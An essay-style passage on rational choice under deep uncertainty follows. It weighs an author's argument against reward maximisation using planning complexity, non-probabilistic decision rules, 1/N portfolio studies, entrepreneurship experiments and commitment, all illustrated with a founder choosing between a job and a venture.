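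Planning becomes easier when observations are informative enough. The method in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) requires that different beliefs about the hidden condition lead to noticeably different observations. Dobson and colleagues require only a way of guessing the condition from the latest observation that is right with at least some fixed probability, whatever the true condition is. If that probability is 0.2, the chance that 20 guesses are all wrong is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. So at least one recent guess was very probably right, and the planner only has to track how likely each guess is to have been the last correct one.

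This takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows roughly as *K* to the power log *K* for a problem of size *K*. For *K* = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ required by an algorithm that needs 2ᴷ, but still too many to carry out in practice. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, no algorithm can do fundamentally better for the whole class.

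All these results hold under plain risk, where the planner knows every probability and reward. They support Glukhov's claim that agents often can't calculate expected reward in time, but not his explanation that the uncertainties are hard to quantify. They also apply well beyond entrepreneurship and crime. In chess, the rules are fixed and the result is clear, but nobody can search every possible continuation. If agents had to finish the calculation before they could rationally maximise anything, no chess player could rationally try to win.

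### Approximation and the cost of thinking

One reply to premise 1 is that an agent can do well enough with an approximation. A chess player looks a few moves ahead, and the founder can compare several plans instead of 10⁴⁶ histories. Lusena and colleagues' results rule out a fast method that always guarantees how far a plan falls short of the best one, so she often won't know the size of the gap. She could still test her methods on problems whose answers she knows. Premise 1 therefore rules out most planning if it requires a *guaranteed* near-maximum, but allows much of it if it requires only that the agent search sensibly.

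Another reply is to judge the agent's way of choosing instead of its calculations. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) attributes *bounded optimality* to Russell and Subramanian. An agent is boundedly optimal if it uses the best program its computer can run in the time available. The agent doesn't have to know that its program is the best, or to have chosen it. For the founder, the program might be "take the job unless three customers have already paid". She can apply this rule by Friday, and it could be the best one someone with her abilities can follow.

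Under this standard, an agent can be rational without computing its expected reward, which contradicts premise 1. But the standard is less helpful to the founder in choosing a rule, because the best rule depends on how often she will face each kind of venture, and under deep uncertainty she doesn't know that.

A third reply treats thinking as an action whose effort must be weighed against its benefit. Suppose a market study would cost the founder 3. It has a 10 per cent chance of showing that the venture is worth 150, in which case she would leave a job worth 100 to pursue it. The study's expected benefit is 0.10 × 50 = 5, more than the 3 it costs, so it is worth buying. But she also had to estimate the 10 per cent and the 150. If the effort of doing so was equivalent to losing 1, she should first have asked whether the estimates were worth making, and answering that would have taken effort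 too.

Ortega and colleagues describe this regress formally. An agent that can't afford to find the policy π with the highest utility *U*(π) might instead maximise

*U*(π) − *C*(π)

where *C*(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. This is just another maximisation problem, usually harder than the first, and solving it has costs that *C* leaves out. If the agent subtracts those costs as well, it creates a third problem, and so on without end. They conclude that no agent can fully account for the costs of its own thinking.

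Their solution is to let something interrupt the agent. It keeps improving its answer until it unexpectedly runs out of time or energy, and then acts on what it has. To an observer, it seems to have balanced utility against the cost of thinking, although it never calculated the cost. Ortega and colleagues represent the result as maximising

Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/α) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

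where *Q*(*x*) is the probability of choosing option *x* before thinking, *P*(*x*) is the probability afterwards, and α measures how much thinking the agent can afford. Suppose the founder starts out equally likely to choose the job, worth 100, or the venture, worth 70. With an α of 0.05 and natural logarithms, she ends up choosing the job with a probability of 82 per cent. With an α of 0 she doesn't think at all and the probability stays at 50 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as α grows.

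Random sampling works well when there are too many options to examine them all. If the founder looks at 100 randomly chosen business plans, she has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one from the best 1 per cent, whether there are ten thousand plans or ten billion. But sampling doesn't help if she can't score the plans she looks at, either because evaluating even one takes too long or because she doesn't know what its results would be worth to her.

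The regress also returns if the founder tries to calculate the best α. An agent can avoid it only by stopping without having calculated that this is the right time to stop, for example because of a deadline, a habit or a rule of thumb. This is a serious problem for premise 1, because deciding how long to think is itself a choice. If the founder had to compute the expected reward of every choice before she could make it rationally, she could never rationally begin, even with only the three rows of her original table.

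## Decision rules that do without expected reward

Premise 4 of Glukhov's argument is that people who can't compute a reward function have to rely on robust heuristics, norms, customs and habits. He illustrates this with a Calvin and Hobbes comic strip rather than data. But decision theorists have defined several rules that don't use probabilities, and the founder can apply them to her payoffs. The job returns 100. The venture returns 0 if the company fails, 80 if it survives as a small firm and 1,000 if it grows large.

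### Rules that need only the payoffs

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. The job's worst outcome is 100 and the venture's is 0, so the founder takes the job. The maxmin rule for sets of probabilities gives the same answer if the set contains every possible assignment. To use maximin, she only has to know that failure would be worse than the job. But she would also refuse the venture if a large company were worth a million and the job were worth 1.

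Savage suggested looking at *regret*, the difference between what an option returns and the most she could have had in the same circumstances.

| What the company would do if she started it | Regret if she takes the job | Regret if she starts the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 100 |
| Survive as a small firm | 0 | 20 |
| Grow large | 900 | 0 |

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks the venture, whose largest regret is 100, over the job, whose largest regret is 900. It picks the venture as long as a large company is worth more than 200.

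Oddly, adding a third option can change which of the first two the rule selects. Suppose a rival firm offers her a post worth 950 if her idea would have failed and nothing otherwise. The venture's largest regret rises to 950, because she might start a company that fails and miss the rival's 950. The job's largest regret is still 900 and the new post's is 1,000, so she now takes the job instead of the venture.

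The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described *satisficing* in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. If the founder insists on a return of at least 50, only the job passes, because the venture might return 0. If she wants 150, only the venture offers any chance of it. Glukhov suggests that AI designers might aim for a "good enough" but stable level of performance instead of a maximum.

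The *affordable loss* rule comes from Saras Sarasvathy's research on experienced entrepreneurs. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) describes it as pursuing satisfactory opportunities without investing more than the people involved can afford to lose. If the company fails, the founder gives up the 100 she could have earned in the job. If she can bear that loss, she may start the company. She can estimate the loss from her own savings and the employer's offer, without forecasting the market. But many bad ventures are affordable too, so she still needs a rough idea of whether success would be satisfactory.

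| Rule | What she has to know | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Which option has the better worst outcome | Job |
| Minimax regret | How far each outcome falls short of the best one available | Venture |
| Satisficing with a floor of 50 | Which outcomes reach the floor | Job |
| Affordable loss | The most she could lose, and whether she could bear it | Venture, if she can bear losing 100 |

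The rules lead to different choices, and the agent can't tell from the payoffs which rule to follow. She has avoided guessing probabilities, but her decision now depends on which rule she picks.

All four rules also require the founder to score the outcomes, but only roughly. Each rule gives her the same answer whether a large company is worth 1,000 or 2,000 to her, so these rules work well when she doesn't know exactly how much an outcome is worth to her.

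These rules work less well when she has overlooked a possible outcome. If a lawsuit she hasn't thought of could leave her with a return below −800, the venture's true largest regret is above 900, and minimax regret favours the job. Her estimate of what she could lose would also be wrong.

### Plans that survive a wrong estimate

Two other methods use some numbers but test how much depends on them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for long-term policy problems. An analyst runs a plan through a model of many possible futures, finds those where it does badly, and looks for a change that would help in them.

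The founder could try this with nine futures, combining three probabilities of a large company (0.02, 0.05 and 0.10) with three values for it (500, 1,000 and 2,000). She keeps the chance of a small firm at 0.25. The venture beats the job in three of the nine futures. She then considers a plan to close a failing company early and earn 50 from a job, as people in Manso's study of self-employment often did. This plan beats the job in five of the nine.

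The five futures don't give her a probability of 5/9, because she has no reason to think that the nine are equally likely. But she has learned that, with a 5 per cent chance of growing large, the company now has to be worth more than 900 to her if it does, instead of 1,600. To learn this, she needed a model that scores each plan in each future, and ranges wide enough to contain the true values.

In *info-gap analysis*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, the agent starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option fails to deliver what she requires. Suppose the founder takes her second record as her best estimate, on which the venture is worth 124. Each percentage point of probability that moves from growth to failure lowers that value by 10, so the venture stays above 100 unless she has overestimated the chance of growth by 2.4 points or more. The job returns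 100 however wrong she is about the market, so it is the safer option if she requires 100. If she requires 110, only the venture can deliver it.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that this method is poorly suited to severe uncertainty, because it examines values near an estimate that may be far from the truth. The founder's case supports his objection. If she starts from her first record, the venture is worth only 70, which is below her requirement of 100 even before she allows for any error.

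### Imitation and norms

The founder could avoid scoring outcomes by doing what most people in her position do, because she would only have to see their choices. But copying *successful* people would bring back a scoring rule, because she would have to recognise success.

Copying other people works if they knew something about the choice. Suppose two people in a town have each had a private hint about whether to start a company, and each hint is right two times in three. Both follow their hints and take jobs. A third person whose own hint favours a company should still copy them, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after the third person should copy them too, so the later choices add no information. But when two independent hints of this quality agree, they are both wrong one time in five, and in that case the whole town makes the same mistake.

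Norms also spare the agent from estimating what an action might bring. Someone who follows the norm "never borrow against your house" only has to recognise such a loan. Glukhov distinguishes strict rules from softer norms and still softer customs. Glukhov also points to simulated markets in which traders with little or no intelligence produce realistic overall results because the market's rules are strict enough.

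But he also observes that a completely rigid set of rules fails when conditions change. To revise a norm, somebody has to notice that following it has turned out badly, which requires some way to tell good results from bad ones. So although an individual can follow a norm without scoring anything, a society needs scores to keep its norms useful.

Glukhov thinks that reward maximisation can't explain norms at all, because people often gain by breaking them. Enforcement weakens this argument, since people who expect punishment or a bad reputation have a reason to comply. The argument is stronger for norms that people follow when nobody is watching.

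### Equal shares against calculated ones

Some of the best evidence that a simple rule can match a calculation comes from investment. An investor with *N* assets can put 1/*N* of her money in each. Or she can calculate the best split with a method the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, but she must first use past data to estimate the assets' average returns and how their returns vary together.

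DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 models of this kind on seven sets of returns. They tested each model on returns from after the period used for its estimates. No model was consistently better than the equal split in return relative to risk, in the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, or in the amount of trading required.

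In their 2006 draft, *1/N*, they explain how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets both have an average return of 8 per cent and the same risk, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. The calculated shares are then proportional to

9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

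These add up to 0.17. Dividing each by that total gives the shares she should hold: 635 per cent of her money in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. She would make this enormous bet instead of a sensible split because of an error of one percentage point.

DeMiguel and his co-authors estimated that the basic model needs about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached similar figures from theory. They use the *Sharpe ratio*, an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If *S* is the best possible monthly ratio and the investor has *T* months of data, the calculated portfolio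 achieves roughly this fraction of *S* when *N* and *T* are both large:

√[(1 − *N*/*T*) / (1 + *N*/(*TS*²))]

With 25 assets, 120 months of data and an *S* of 0.144, which is close to the American stock market's ratio, the fraction is about 27 per cent. If the equal split achieves 85 per cent, as Yuan and Zhou assume, the calculated portfolio would need about 3,205 months of data to match it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularized the result for 50 assets with a story in which investors can turn to the complicated model in the year 2500. Collins quotes the story in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and warns that the research behind it is messier. DeMiguel and his co-authors used the equal split as a benchmark for other methods and weren't recommending it.

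*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blamed the poor results on estimating returns from short recent samples. It found that calculated portfolios beat equal ones when investors used longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions. Kritzman and colleagues defended this view again in 2025 on the website of State Street, a financial company. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) argued that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from the calculation.

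*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no method won everywhere. But methods from the original study beat the equal split on the Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the original. Since Gelmini and Uberti counted results as significant at the 10 per cent level, about seven wins could be due to chance. They think the calculated portfolios did better mainly because markets had become more volatile. More methods won when given all the earlier data instead of only the last ten years.

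Theory also helps to explain when equal shares are best. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of combining several forecasts, using a table of *covariances*, which measure how the forecasts' errors vary together. Equal weights give the smallest error variance exactly when every row of the table has the same total. For instance, if two forecasts' errors each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 1, both rows total 5, so the forecasts should count equally. If the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is 0, the best weights are 20 and 80 per cent. In forecasts of American stock returns, equal weights were close to ideal one month ahead, but optimised weights did better over one or two years.

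Extreme ignorance about returns can also be a reason to divide money equally among investments. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that an investor who plans for the worst case ends up with an equal split as the range of possible returns widens. The same choice can come from a rule of thumb or a long calculation.

These results support premise 4 to the extent that they show a simple rule can do better than a calculation with poor estimates. But the founder can't split herself evenly between a job and a company. The researchers also compared the rules using hundreds of months of returns, and she has no comparable record for her venture.

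### How founders decide

Dew and his co-authors studied entrepreneurs more directly. They gave 27 expert founders and 37 business students the same detailed description of an imaginary product and asked them to think aloud as they planned a company around it. Each expert had started several companies and had more than 15 years of experience and a record of superior performance. Participants first described what information they would want and how they would get it, then received market research and made specific decisions.

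The students mostly used the research to choose target customers and followed textbook methods for reaching them. The experts gave the forecasts little weight, ignored them or argued against them. They worked with what they could control and were willing to change their goals along the way.

This fits Glukhov's claim that people in business rely on heuristics. But it doesn't show that the heuristics made the experts successful. The experts and students also differed in age, experience and training. In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this by repeating the method with expert managers instead of students.

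Choosing only successful founders creates another problem, which better comparison groups can't remove. Suppose 1,000 people ignore forecasts and have the founder's original chances, so 50 of them build large companies and their average return is 70. Another 1,000 follow forecasts into safer businesses. Ten of them build large companies and the other 990 end up with small firms, for an average return of about 89. Five in six founders of large companies ignored forecasts, even though following them gave a higher average return.

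Experiments can avoid this problem. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both received ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. One group was also taught to state a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The other group followed their own intuitions, which usually led them to familiar methods such as trial and error. Over about a year, the founders who learned to test hypotheses performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

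A 2024 study by Camuffo and co-authors combined four trials with 759 firms, including the original 116. Founders who received the training were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to make a few major changes to it, rather than none or many.

The training in these trials taught founders to find out sooner that an idea was bad, even though it didn't give them a reliable expected reward. This suggests that founders under deep uncertainty can do more than fall back on habit. They still had to decide beforehand what result would count against the idea, so they needed at least a coarse scoring rule.

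### Is a good heuristic just a way to maximise reward?

A defender of reward maximisation can accept all this evidence and still hold that a heuristic is rational only because it brings more reward on average than the alternatives, after accounting for the time and effort of calculating. The portfolio researchers seem to agree, since they judged the equal split by its returns.

This answer works when there is a record of similar cases. But suppose one rule for founders raises the average return by 30 compared with another. With the standard deviation of 216 from the founder's original table, researchers would need roughly 800 founders following each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1,600, is more than twice the number in Camuffo's four trials together. Even then, the result would apply to the founder only if her venture resembled those in the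 study.

Under deep uncertainty, a maximiser therefore often can't show that a heuristic brings more reward on average. This is just as much a problem for Glukhov. He writes that expectations "do not work" for an agent who makes a particular choice only once, but he also calls the heuristics robust. The usual way to show that a rule is robust, meaning that it works tolerably well across many situations, is to see how it has done in them.

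Some rules have a justification that doesn't depend on averages. The founder can check from the contract that the job returns 100, and if she needs at least 50 to pay her rent, that is a good reason to take it. A maximiser might reply that the founder is still maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for any return of at least 50 and 0 for anything less. The job then has an expected utility of 1, and the venture has less if she gives failure any chance at all. But this reply doesn't work for minimax regret. Under that rule, the rival firm's offer made her switch from the venture to the job, and no fixed utilities for the returns can produce that switch. A maximiser would have to count regret as part of each outcome or call the rule irrational.

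### Committing to a plan

Glukhov claims that commitment to a policy is wilfully suboptimal and cannot be reduced to reward optimisation or incentives. He thinks commitment explains behaviour such as repeated entrepreneurship, marriage and friendship.

He relies on Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), but Sen's subject was narrower. For Sen, a person acts from commitment if he chooses something he believes will leave him worse off than another available option. His example is someone who tries to stop the torture of others because it is wrong, although knowing about it doesn't make him feel worse. A founder who works through a bad year because she expects to succeed isn't committed in this sense, but one who keeps a failing company open for her employees' sake may be. Sen mainly criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interests. An agent could maximise reward without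 fitting that assumption, since her reward could include her employees' welfare.

Committing can even maximise the founder's own reward, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling made famous in his work on bargaining. Suppose a talented engineer will join her only if she promises to keep the company going for six years. With him, the company has a 10 per cent chance of growing large, a 25 per cent chance of surviving as a small firm and a 65 per cent chance of failing, which makes the venture worth 120. Without the promise, she has her original chances but can close a failing company early and earn 50 from a job, which makes the venture worth 105. So she should make the promise, although keeping it means giving up the 50 from a job if the company fails.

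If she signs a binding contract, she has no decision to make later. But if she only gives the engineer her word, she can still quit if she sees in the third year that the company is failing. An agent who maximises reward from that moment on will quit, and an engineer who foresees this won't join. An agent who picks the best overall plan and sticks to it does better on average, because the engineer can trust her. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to such a plan once breaking it would bring more reward. Edward McClennen defended doing so and called it *resolute choice*.

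Glukhov is therefore right that commitment can conflict with choosing the most rewarding action at each moment. But commitment can still serve reward maximisation, contrary to what he infers, because an agent can also maximise reward over whole plans.

Commitment may matter most to founders who want to create a market rather than predict one. *To Shape or Adapt* (Rindova and Courtney, 2020) contrasts companies that adapt to uncertainty through continuous experiments with companies that try to shape their market through large investments. Customers and suppliers may join only if they believe the company will stay, so a large investment can help create the market it depends on. The paper presents a theory of strategy and does not test which approach earns more.

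The founder still can't tell from these arguments whether to promise the engineer six years. The promise is worth making only if he would raise the chance of a large company from 5 per cent to more than 8.5 per cent, assuming the chance of a small firm stays the same. If she has no probabilities, she can't check this or compute the value of the venture. She can instead decide how many years she could bear to lose and offer the engineer that many.
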